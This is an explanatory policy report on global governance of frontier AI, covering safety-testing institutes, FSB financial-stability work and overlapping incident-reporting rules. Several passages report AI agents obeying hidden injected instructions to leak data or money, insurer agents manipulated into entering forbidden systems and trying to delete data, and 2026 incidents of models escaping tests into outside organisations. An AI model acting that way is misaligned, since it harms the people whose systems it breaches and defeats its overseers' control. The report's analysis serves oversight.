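Each score was fair for its own set-up, but if a law had set a capability threshold of 80, only the American test would have triggered it.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that tested safeguards against privacy violations, crime, copyright infringement and jailbreaks. Singapore tested both models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages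 than in English, with gaps of up to about 10 to 15%.

The institutes' published disagreement rates compare human reviewers with the AI judge, not one institute with another. The judge disagreed with the reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases, and in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The disagreement was most often over an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge accepted.

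Four South Korean reviewers also disagreed, sometimes sharply, and a reviewer might reverse an earlier verdict on a second reading. Canadian reviewers noticed that a copyright question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016. In Britain it stays protected until the end of 2035, so a model that supplied the full text could fail a British test and pass a Canadian one.

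The second exercise also had a hacking strand, which Britain ran on Mistral Large. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

The third exercise tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the strand on fraud and data leaks, which had 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the two agents tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of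 cases, depending on the judge and the language.

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 119 puzzles. They started with a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, clearly hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, so an evaluator who read only that list would adjust the wrong one.

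Some attempts failed because of faults in the tests rather than a lack of hacking skill. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more careful institute could have fixed the faults and given the same models higher scores.

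*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's part in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, and Canada analysed several languages, but there is no record that either ran a model. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. The published exercises therefore cover only models that are now far behind the frontier. However, wrong file names and badly chosen limits can spoil a test of any model.

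### What mutual recognition would need

The network's guidance says that evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way but can use different prompts, because a prompt that works well for one model may lead them to underestimate another. This flexibility makes sense for research, but it makes scores harder for a regulator to interpret, since a low score could mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to elicit it.

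A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is easier for another government to accept than a low one. If the British institute gets a model to break into a well-defended network and keeps the transcript, a Japanese official has good reason to believe that the model can do it. If the institute tries and fails, another team with better prompts or more computing power might still succeed. Governments could therefore start by recognising each other's findings of danger, and accept findings of safety only under stricter conditions.

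Laboratories in other industries usually prove their competence through accreditation to a common standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and through trials in which several of them measure the same sample. The 2024 pilot worked much like these trials. To accept one another's tests of frontier models, the institutes would also have to confirm that they had tested the same version with the same safeguards, agree on scoring, and share their settings and transcripts. Sharing transcripts may be the hardest part, since they can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Each country would also need a law or an agreement allowing its authorities to act on foreign results. So far the network has published advice on methods but no agreement to accept one another's tests.

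Mutual recognition of test results would be easiest to start with open-weight models, because every member can download the same files and repeat a test. For unreleased models, a country like Kenya would have to trust the few institutes that have access, so recognition would be largely one-sided. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work.

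### Should the institutes become regulators?

The institutes have good reasons to remain technical bodies rather than become regulators. The Tony Blair Institute feared that the British institute would lose developers' trust if it became a regulator. Scientists at a technical body can also report an ambiguous result without having to decide whether a product may go on sale. CAISI's tasks include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so the United States would be unlikely to stay in a network of regulators. And if the British institute had been a regulator, it would have had to investigate its own conduct after its testing accident in August.

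The main objection is that a test changes little if the developer can ignore it. When the British institute finds a dangerous ability, it can only warn the company and its own minister. The reports from September 2026 also weaken the argument from trust, since having no power evidently did not guarantee the institute access. CAISI isn't entirely separate from enforcement. It belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5 in June, so a developer has little reason to assume that a bad result will remain a scientific matter.

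A government could give an institute the right to test models without the power to ban them. American aviation works roughly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. A similar division for AI would have prevented the British institute's access problem in September and left release decisions to another body. But a company that has to hand over a model might provide only what the law requires and withhold the version without safeguards. The EU AI Office now both tests models and enforces the rules, so its first compulsory evaluations should show whether developers cooperate less with a tester that can fine them.

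## Why have financial-stability bodies taken up frontier AI?

Financial authorities became interested in frontier AI because a model that can break into computer networks can break into those of banks. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) sought a briefing from a developer, warned the G20 and published advice for financial firms. The FSB has no authority over developers, but its members include the United States and China, unlike those of the network of testing institutes. It also has 17 years' experience of persuading governments to carry out legally non-binding agreements.

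### What the FSB is

The G20 created the FSB in 2009. According to the FSB (2026), its members are the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and the groups of supervisors that write global standards for banking, securities and insurance. It also works with about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts the FSB's secretariat in Basel, Switzerland. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB.

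FSB decisions have no legal force. Members agree on a policy by consensus, a standard-setting body often works out the details, and each government then puts the result into its own law. In 2015, for example, the FSB agreed that the world's largest banks should issue enough debt that investors, rather than taxpayers, would bear the losses if one failed. HSBC has to do so because the Bank of England requires it.

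The FSB assessed AI in finance in 2017 and 2024, and reported to the G20 in October 2025 on how authorities could monitor its adoption. Until 2026, this work was mostly about AI that financial firms chose to use.

### What the other financial bodies have done

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has focused on the economic effects of the AI boom. In October 2025 it warned that disappointing returns could cause a sharp fall in technology shares, and in January 2026 it listed this among the main risks to world growth. The BIS, which serves as a bank for central banks, mostly does research. It told the G20 in October 2025 how central banks use AI in their own work, and its economists later described how the AI boom was coming to depend on borrowed money.

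The Basel Committee, which writes global standards for banks, has dealt with AI mainly through broader rules. The principles it published in December 2025 on how banks should manage outside suppliers apply to AI companies as they do to any other supplier. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a report on AI in capital markets in March 2025 and a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. GFMA, a lobby group for large banks and brokers, cites the toolkit in its comments to the FSB (GFMA, 2026). The International Association of Insurance Supervisors explained in July 2025 how its existing principles apply when insurers use AI, for instance to set premiums or assess claims.

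This work mostly helps supervisors understand how financial firms use AI, and is little help with models that criminals use against those firms.

### Cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The FSB could not demand a briefing, but National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats* reports that Anthropic agreed to brief the FSB's members on the model at Bailey's request.

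The damage from an attack on one bank can spread because banks owe one another money throughout the day. If a large bank cannot send payments, others don't receive cash they were counting on. Customers of healthy banks may also withdraw their savings if they can't tell which bank will be next. Since banks run much of the same software, an attacker who finds a single flaw may be able to use it against many of them at once.

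Repairing the flaws can also cause harm. FSB members agreed in June 2026 that software patches were important but warned that hurried or badly installed ones could make problems worse, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though no attacker was involved. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, banks will have less time to test each patch before installing it.

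AI also helps banks find flaws in their own systems and detect intruders, so it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The European Central Bank has already told euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the heightened threat, as PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports.

### Dependence on the same suppliers

Financial firms buy cloud computing from a few large companies and get most of the AI models they use from a few developers. This concentration worries the Financial Stability Board (FSB) more than it might worry any single bank.

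Suppose ten banks each depend on a supplier that has a 1% chance of failing in any month. In one case, each bank has its own supplier, and the suppliers fail independently. In the other, all ten share one supplier.

| | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank loses its service in a month | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of banks affected per month | 0.1 | 0.1 |
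| At least one bank affected | About once in 10 months | Once in 100 months |
| Five or more banks affected together | About once in 40 million months | Once in 100 months |

If ten banks use separate suppliers, the chance that a particular five lose their service while the other five keep it is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about one in 10.5 billion. There are 252 ways to choose five banks out of ten, so the chance that exactly five lose service is roughly one in 42 million. Including the cases with six or more barely changes the result. Five or more banks would lose service together about once in three million years, whereas all ten would do so about every eight years if they shared a supplier.

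Each bank faces the same 1% risk in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference. To see the danger, the supervisor would have to look at all ten together and know who supplies them.

Banks can also share a supplier without knowing it. Suppose the ten separate suppliers all run on the same cloud service, which has a 0.1% chance of failing each month. All ten banks would lose their service together about once every 1,000 months, or 83 years, which is about 40,000 times as often as the banks would expect from their separate contracts. In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's American cloud regions disrupted services around the world, including those of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain.

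The calculation leaves out some advantages of a shared supplier. A large cloud company's systems may be far more reliable than any a small bank could build, and the company can afford better security. If the shared supplier failed only once in 1,000 months, each bank would have a tenth as many interruptions as before. But the banks would still all be interrupted at once, which is much harder for an economy to absorb than separate interruptions.

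For frontier models, the risk is probably still smaller than for cloud services. The FSB found in June 2026 that banks were quickly adopting AI for internal work, such as processing documents and detecting fraud, but were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. Losing a model for a day would slow down many employees, but payments would mostly continue. That could change as banks give more work to AI agents. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed that all customers can lose a model on the same evening even when nothing has broken.

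A shared model can also cause trouble when it is working normally. If many investment firms ask the same model how to react to bad news, they may get similar advice and try to sell the same bonds at once.

### Debt-financed investment

Companies have borrowed heavily to build AI data centres and may not earn enough to repay the debt. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that Bailey is particularly concerned about the growing investments that AI companies and large cloud providers make in one another.

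Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company records the rent as revenue and borrows more to build data centres. If the developer's customers then spend less than expected, the developer rents fewer computers, and the cloud company has less revenue to repay its debt. Insurers and pension funds that lent to the cloud company could lose money even if they never bought shares in an AI company.

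Borrowing by investors makes a fall in prices worse. Someone who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money loses 40% of their own money when the shares fall by 20%, and may have to sell quickly to repay the lender. Such sales push prices down further.

In November 2025 the FSB's members were mainly worried about high share prices. A year later, they also worried about whether AI companies could repay their debts. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) shows that the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve raised similar concerns that month.

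This risk complicates the case for controlling model releases. A government that delayed a dangerous model would reduce the risk of cyberattacks but might also frighten investors, since the developer would earn less than its lenders had expected. That gives finance ministries a reason to want predictable rules instead of sudden orders, though it is not a good reason to release the model.

### Bailey's letters to the G20

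In a two-page letter, Bailey (2026) raised cyber risk and the financial risks of the AI boom with the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, who met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. The letter discussed frontier AI after fragile government-bond markets, private credit (loans that investment funds make outside the banking system) and investors' growing use of borrowed money.

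Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern. He told financial firms to find and fix flaws faster, and to make sure they could rebuild critical systems from "bare metal". This means starting again on empty machines, because an attacker may have corrupted the operating systems as well as the data. He also asked firms and authorities to make sure shared technology suppliers could withstand an attack.

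Bailey wrote in the letter that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to oversee how companies build, release and use advanced models (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). He also wrote that supporting safe and responsible release "on a global basis should in my view be a priority" (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026).

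The phrase "in my view" suggests that Bailey was giving his own opinion, not a position agreed by all FSB members. In its press release, the FSB did not specify what steps governments should take, and promised only to consider what it can do "within its mandate and expertise". Bailey was still right to go to finance ministers, because they control budgets and sit in cabinets, and so can press for a law that a central bank governor has no power to propose.

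His October letter accompanied reports that the American G20 presidency had requested. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduces the FSB's announcement, which lists AI, volatile government bonds and private credit among the main risks. The announcement emphasizes safe adoption of AI across the financial system and does not repeat the August request about the release of models.

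### The "sound practices" for using AI

The adoption work has produced the FSB's most detailed text on AI so far. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published on 10 June, proposed 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Anyone could comment until 22 July, and the FSB published the final version on 15 October.

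Four of the practices are about running the organisation. A firm's board should decide what it wants from AI and how much risk it will accept, and managers should make clear who is responsible, include AI in their ordinary risk management and keep their methods up to date. The other eight apply to each use of AI, from choosing a model and checking its data to supervising its work and planning for the loss of a supplier.

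For example, a bank that wants a model to help assess loan applications should first work out how much harm a wrong answer could do. It should test the model before and after introducing it, decide which decisions an employee must review, and plan how to keep assessing applications if the supplier fails. A small bank that uses the same model to summarise meetings could do much less.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version gives more attention to AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. It also describes how, during testing at a large life insurer, people manipulated the company's AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found the problem before the agents could do any damage, which supports the FSB's advice on testing.

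The practices are voluntary, and the FSB states that they are not an international standard. Orrick (2026), a law firm, points out that the FSB did not develop them to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help firms respond to those risks. A bank could follow all 12 practices and still be attacked by someone using a model the bank had never bought.

GFMA asked the FSB to keep the practices and case studies from becoming detailed requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's point that avoiding AI can be risky too, since a bank without it may miss more fraud. Another law firm, Skadden, expects the practices to influence supervisors anyway (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). That seems likely, because a supervisor who asks why a bank keeps no record of its AI systems can now point to advice that 24 jurisdictions helped to write, and most banks will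 not want to dispute it.

### Priorities for 2027

The FSB's members met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. They agreed that the arrival of advanced AI models had increased the risks to the financial system. They discussed further work on keeping services running during disruptions, on the links between AI and fraud, and on whether the FSB should revise its earlier publications to reflect recent developments.

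AI will be one of the FSB's priorities in 2027, along with stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency), non-bank financial firms, and cheaper cross-border payments. The FSB will publish the final plan early that year. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the AI work discussed in Basel was about the financial sector's own preparations. The proposed tasks apparently did not include how developers should release their models.

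### Why supervisors cannot reach the developer

A banking supervisor's powers come from the bank's licence. The European Central Bank can inspect a large bank in Frankfurt, ask how it tested an AI model, and make it hold more capital against possible losses or stop using the model. But a developer in San Francisco that built the model needs no licence from the European Central Bank to train it or sell it to anyone else.

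This matters most for cyberattacks. A supervisor can make banks harder to attack but has no control over how capable the attacker's tools are. Even a bank that has never used AI is exposed, and so are the electricity and telephone companies it depends on. The authorities that know most about the possible damage to the financial system therefore have no part in deciding whether to release the model that might cause it.

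Financial supervisors could still help the authorities that do have such powers. A central bank knows which old software keeps a payment system running and how long the economy could manage without it. A testing institute could use that information to design more realistic tests, and a government could use the results when deciding how much time banks need to prepare for a release.

### Do rules for critical suppliers close the gap?

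The EU and Britain have extended financial supervision to some non-financial companies. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities identify the technology suppliers that the financial sector depends on most. In November 2025 they published a first list of 19 companies, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

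For each supplier, one of the three authorities leads the oversight. It can demand documents, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million over six months.

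A supplier may reject the recommendations, but it has to explain why, and the authority can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. That would be hard with a cloud company that hosts half a country's banks, because the order could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

Britain's rules for critical suppliers to financial firms took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set requirements for them, investigate them and restrict their services to those firms. A critical supplier must show that it can keep important services running and recover from a serious incident. A House of Commons committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet named any companies.

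Both laws partly address the problem of shared suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to frontier models through their clouds, so supervisors can ask what would happen to banks if one of those models became unavailable. They could also add a model developer to the list once enough financial firms depended on it directly. DORA requires banks to keep registers of their technology contracts, which should show supervisors some of the hidden connections in the ten-bank example.

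The laws do much less about frontier risks because they cover the service that a supplier provides to financial firms. A model could be secure and always available to banks, and still be very good at helping criminals. Neither law lets a financial supervisor set a capability threshold or delay a release because of what other customers might do with the model. They also could not have kept Fable 5 running in June, when the developer was following an order from its own government.

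Most other countries have no comparable powers over foreign suppliers. The FSB has tried to spread better practice through recommendations on third-party risk, which also begin with the financial firm and its contracts. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a review of how members have carried out the recommendations.

### How FSB peer review works

Since the FSB can't enforce its policies, it relies on members to examine one another and publish the results. A country review looks at one member's rules and how well they work, while a thematic review compares many members on a single subject.

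In a country review, the authorities first answer a detailed questionnaire. A team of officials from other members studies the answers, talks to the authorities and industry, and drafts a report. The other members discuss the draft with the country, and the FSB publishes the final version with its recommendations. The country is later expected to report on what it has done about them.

The recent review of Spain, for example, covered cyber resilience. According to the FSB's *Press* page, the reviewers recommended that Spanish authorities develop a full picture of the threats, analyse banks' registers of technology contracts at national level and create a single channel for reporting incidents. Spain does not have to follow this advice, but other finance ministries, investors and journalists can read it.

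The Basel Committee runs a stricter programme, which grades each member's banking rules against the international standard. In 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades. One reason was that the EU had exempted banks from holding capital against certain losses on derivatives contracts with ordinary companies. The EU kept that exemption in its later banking law. The bad grade evidently did not persuade a large member to give up an exemption it considered to be in its interest.

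### How well members carried out their reforms

In 2025, at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency, the FSB began to review how well its members had kept their promises. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and Federal Reserve official, led the work with four serving members of the FSB. Their criticism is more convincing because they were insiders.

In its October interim report, the FSB (2025) examined about 15 years of reforms and found that "full, timely and consistent implementation" had "not been completely achieved". The final parts of Basel III, the main set of international rules on bank capital, date from 2017 and were due to apply from January 2023. Britain postponed most of them until January 2027, and the EU delayed its new rules on trading risks, because neither wanted its banks to face higher costs than their American competitors.

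The results were better for rules on closing failing banks without a taxpayer rescue. PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report* quotes the FSB as calling progress "evident but uneven", and reports that most jurisdictions had brought their basic legal powers into line with the international standard. But a thematic review in October 2026 found gaps in arrangements for lending public money to a bank while authorities wind it down or restructure it.

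Crypto-assets are the closest comparison with AI, since they also develop quickly and cross borders easily. The FSB agreed on a framework for them in 2023. Two years later, the FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* reported significant gaps and inconsistencies, which allowed companies to move to places with weaker rules. Rules on stablecoins were especially slow to appear.

In October 2025, Bailey told the G20 of rising concerns that "the impetus to implement reforms may be weakening" (FSB, 2025). The final review, published in October 2026, looked at whether the FSB could design policies that are easier to carry out. Better design may help, but it would not have removed the main obstacle to Basel III, competition between financial centres.

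On this record, peer review works reasonably well when governments remember a recent crisis and already want the reform. It is much weaker when a rule would put a country's own companies at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is also the usual objection to strict rules on frontier AI.

An FSB for AI would also need national authorities to review. When the FSB's reviewers visit a country, they find a central bank and a supervisor with legal powers over every bank, and they can ask how well those authorities use their powers. In most countries, reviewers of frontier AI would find no authority with powers over developers, so they would first have to recommend creating one.

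## Where do mandates overlap, and what does nobody cover?

All five kinds of body give advice on frontier AI, but only regulators can bind a developer, and only in their own territory. For each kind, the table shows the strongest power any body has over frontier models or their developers. "Advice" includes voluntary standards and tests the developer has agreed to.

| Function | Standards organisations | Regulators | Forums | Testing institutes | Financial-stability bodies |
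|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Standards | Advice | Binding | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Evaluation | Advice | Binding | Advice | Advice | Nothing |
| Licensing and enforcement | Nothing | Binding | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | Advice | Binding | Advice | Nothing | Advice |
| Emergency response | Nothing | Binding | Nothing | Nothing | Advice |
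| Verification | Advice | Binding | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The rows for science and standards are full because governments give up very little by helping to write a report or a voluntary text. Some of the repetition is useful, since a bank supervisor and a diplomat need different documents. Work in the emptier rows requires a government or a company to share secrets or accept someone else's decision.

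Some empty cells are reasonable, since nobody wants standards bodies to impose fines. Emergency response and verification are more worrying, because they depend almost entirely on regulators but often have to work across borders. Regulators can also do less than their column suggests. The EU's AI Office can check what a company tells it about a model, but no regulator can check what another government does. The "advice" on verification only means certifying a company's procedures under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

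### What political scientists mean by a regime complex

In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea of a regime complex, which they defined as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They examined who has rights over seeds and the genes in them. The UN's food agency, a convention on biodiversity, a treaty on plant breeders' rights and the World Trade Organization all had rules on this, and none could overrule the others.

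Researchers found that governments took disputes to whichever body was most likely to agree with them, a practice known as forum shopping. A government that had lost in one body might also promote a contradictory rule in another, hoping the conflict would force a change.

Robert Keohane and Victor were more positive in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that when governments' interests differ too much for a single treaty, a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily, and groups of countries can act on the subjects they agree on. Daniel Drezner had argued in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that such arrangements favour powerful states, which can afford enough lawyers and diplomats to follow every forum and pick the one that suits them best.

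Both arguments fit frontier AI quite well. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call, promoted its own approach through Pax Silica and the G20, and remained in the network of testing institutes. Few other countries have that much choice. But the rules on seeds were mostly binding treaties, so they could contradict each other in law. Frontier AI more often has several bodies giving similar advice that none of them can enforce.

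### A worked example: a model escapes during a test

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer in San Francisco discovers that a model it was testing has gained access to the systems of a software company in the Netherlands. Nobody is hurt. The model is not on the market, but its predecessor is, and a bank in Frankfurt and another in Singapore use that one to write software. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice and is large enough to fall under the AI laws of California and New York.

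Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside organisations during tests. In the example, these are the main reporting rules:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | First deadline | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer to AI Office | 5 days after learning that its model was involved | Probably, if the AI Act covers the test |
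| California's SB 53 | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Bank to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after noticing it | Only if the incident disrupts the bank |
| Singapore's financial rules | Bank to the Monetary Authority | 1 hour after discovery | Only if the incident seriously affects the bank |

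The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A breach may still be spreading, which may be why its deadline is shorter than the one for a death. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

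It is less clear whether the developer has a legal duty to report at all. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. A break-in that damages nothing may not qualify, although the code explicitly lists cyberattacks. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not settle this because it covers high-risk systems and omits the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

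OpenAI's reports show how much room this leaves for interpretation. The company notified the AI Office of the July break-in at Hugging Face but not of two other incidents, one involving a software registry and the other a German-language website, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed the registry incident in September, about four months after it happened. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations. Euractiv suggests the company may be reading the duty narrowly.

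California's definition is narrower still. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The developer in the example would also have to report that its model had deceived it to get around its controls, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer itself decides whether the risk is materially higher. If it found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

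*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the bar for reporting an incident as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the article, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI complains that with a bar this high, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". The California statute is somewhat broader than Booth's description, since one injury is enough if a loss of control caused it, but Arnold's criticism still applies to the example.

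New York's deadline is much shorter, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said on X that the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident, but that the final version does not. Davis Polk explains that reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. A financial supervisor would therefore hear directly from the developer about any incident that met the definition.

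Neither bank in the example has anything to report, because its own systems are working. If the model got in through an unknown flaw in a commercial product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might require the product's maker to warn the European authorities within 24 hours. The Act's reporting duties began in September 2026. This duty applies only if a "malicious actor" exploited the flaw, and it is uncertain whether a model under test is one. The Dutch company would have to notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours if the breach put people's personal data at risk.

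### Who can order a halt, and who has no right to know

In practice, only the developer can stop the test immediately. The AI Office can take a model off the European market, but the new model is not on that market. The office could order the developer to reduce the risk if the Act covers the test, and it could act against the predecessor if that model had the same dangerous abilities. The attorneys general of California and New York can seek fines under these laws but cannot use them to halt a test.

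The US Commerce Department could try to cut off foreign users of the predecessor, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, but that would not stop American staff from testing the new one. The European Central Bank could tell the Frankfurt bank to stop using the predecessor, but that would not affect the test either. Dutch police could investigate and ask the United States for help, but this would probably take much longer than the incident.

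None of the three rules for developers requires the company to tell the victim. According to Booth, Hugging Face reported the July break-in to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

The two banks have no right to know about the incident either. Under DORA, a bank's contract for an important service must require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect that service, but a different model's escape would not necessarily affect it. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on a model. The Frankfurt bank could use this channel if it had built its own software on one, but the office would not have to tell the bank about the incident.

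Singapore's financial supervisor would depend on goodwill to see incident reports filed in the EU or California. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if a suitable confidentiality arrangement is in place. According to Counsel Stack's text of the California law, state officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The text does not mention foreign authorities, and it exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. The British testing institute and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) have no right to receive reports from anyone.

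### What overlap costs

If the developer took slightly more than 12 weeks to resolve the incident, it would have to send the AI Office a first report, three updates and a final report. If the incident also met the American definitions, it would have to send one report each to California and New York. These reports would cost a frontier developer little money, but the engineers who can explain the incident are also the ones trying to contain it, and the first deadlines fall within the same few days.

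Both states can accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own. This saves little work for now because the United States has no federal law on frontier AI, and neither state's provision covers reports written for EU regulators. Regulators would find it easier to agree to accept one another's forms than to agree on the reporting duty itself.

Different definitions of an incident do more lasting harm. The same break-in could be a serious breach under the EU code but not count as an incident under California law. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be an incident if it caused harm and a hazard if it only could have. Official counts from the three would not be comparable, so governments could not tell whether such events were becoming more frequent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that proposals for new reporting systems also conflict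 in their design and aims.

Overlap also lets companies and governments choose the easiest forum. American technology companies pressed European standard-writers to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard with less demanding requirements. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be withholding new models from the British testing institute, although both had agreements with its American counterpart. Security concerns might justify such a choice, but a developer that can choose its tester has some influence over the testing.

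New York's law shows how a weaker rule can spread. Bores blames lobbying by OpenAI, the investment firm a16z and others for the changes to his bill, which brought some of its main definitions into line with California's. Companies can reasonably ask for the same definitions in both states, but lawmakers could also have matched them by strengthening California's law.

### What overlap gains

When one authority lacks the power to act, another may have it. OpenAI probably had no duty under California law to report the July incident, but Herbosch and co-author Hannes Bastians conclude that it was reportable under the EU's AI Act. The AI Office therefore received a formal report about a San Francisco company, though California officials may have had no right to demand one.

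California legislated on frontier AI when Congress had not. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, although the US government did not. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board's members on a model, even though none of them could have compelled it to.

A second body helps most when it has different powers or members from the first. The AI Office could compel an answer, and the FSB could bring together finance officials from the United States and China. Another set of voluntary principles for the same companies would not have done either.

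### Models used only inside the company

California requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and to follow their own plan. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Booth's July 2026 claim that no laws govern the security of models used inside a company is therefore slightly too strong.

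But each developer decides what its plan contains, and the summaries are confidential. The law also covers few companies. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to count as a large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others may qualify without the public knowing, because companies do not have to publish how much computing power they used.

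The EU's position may soon become clearer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. People familiar with the matter believe the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

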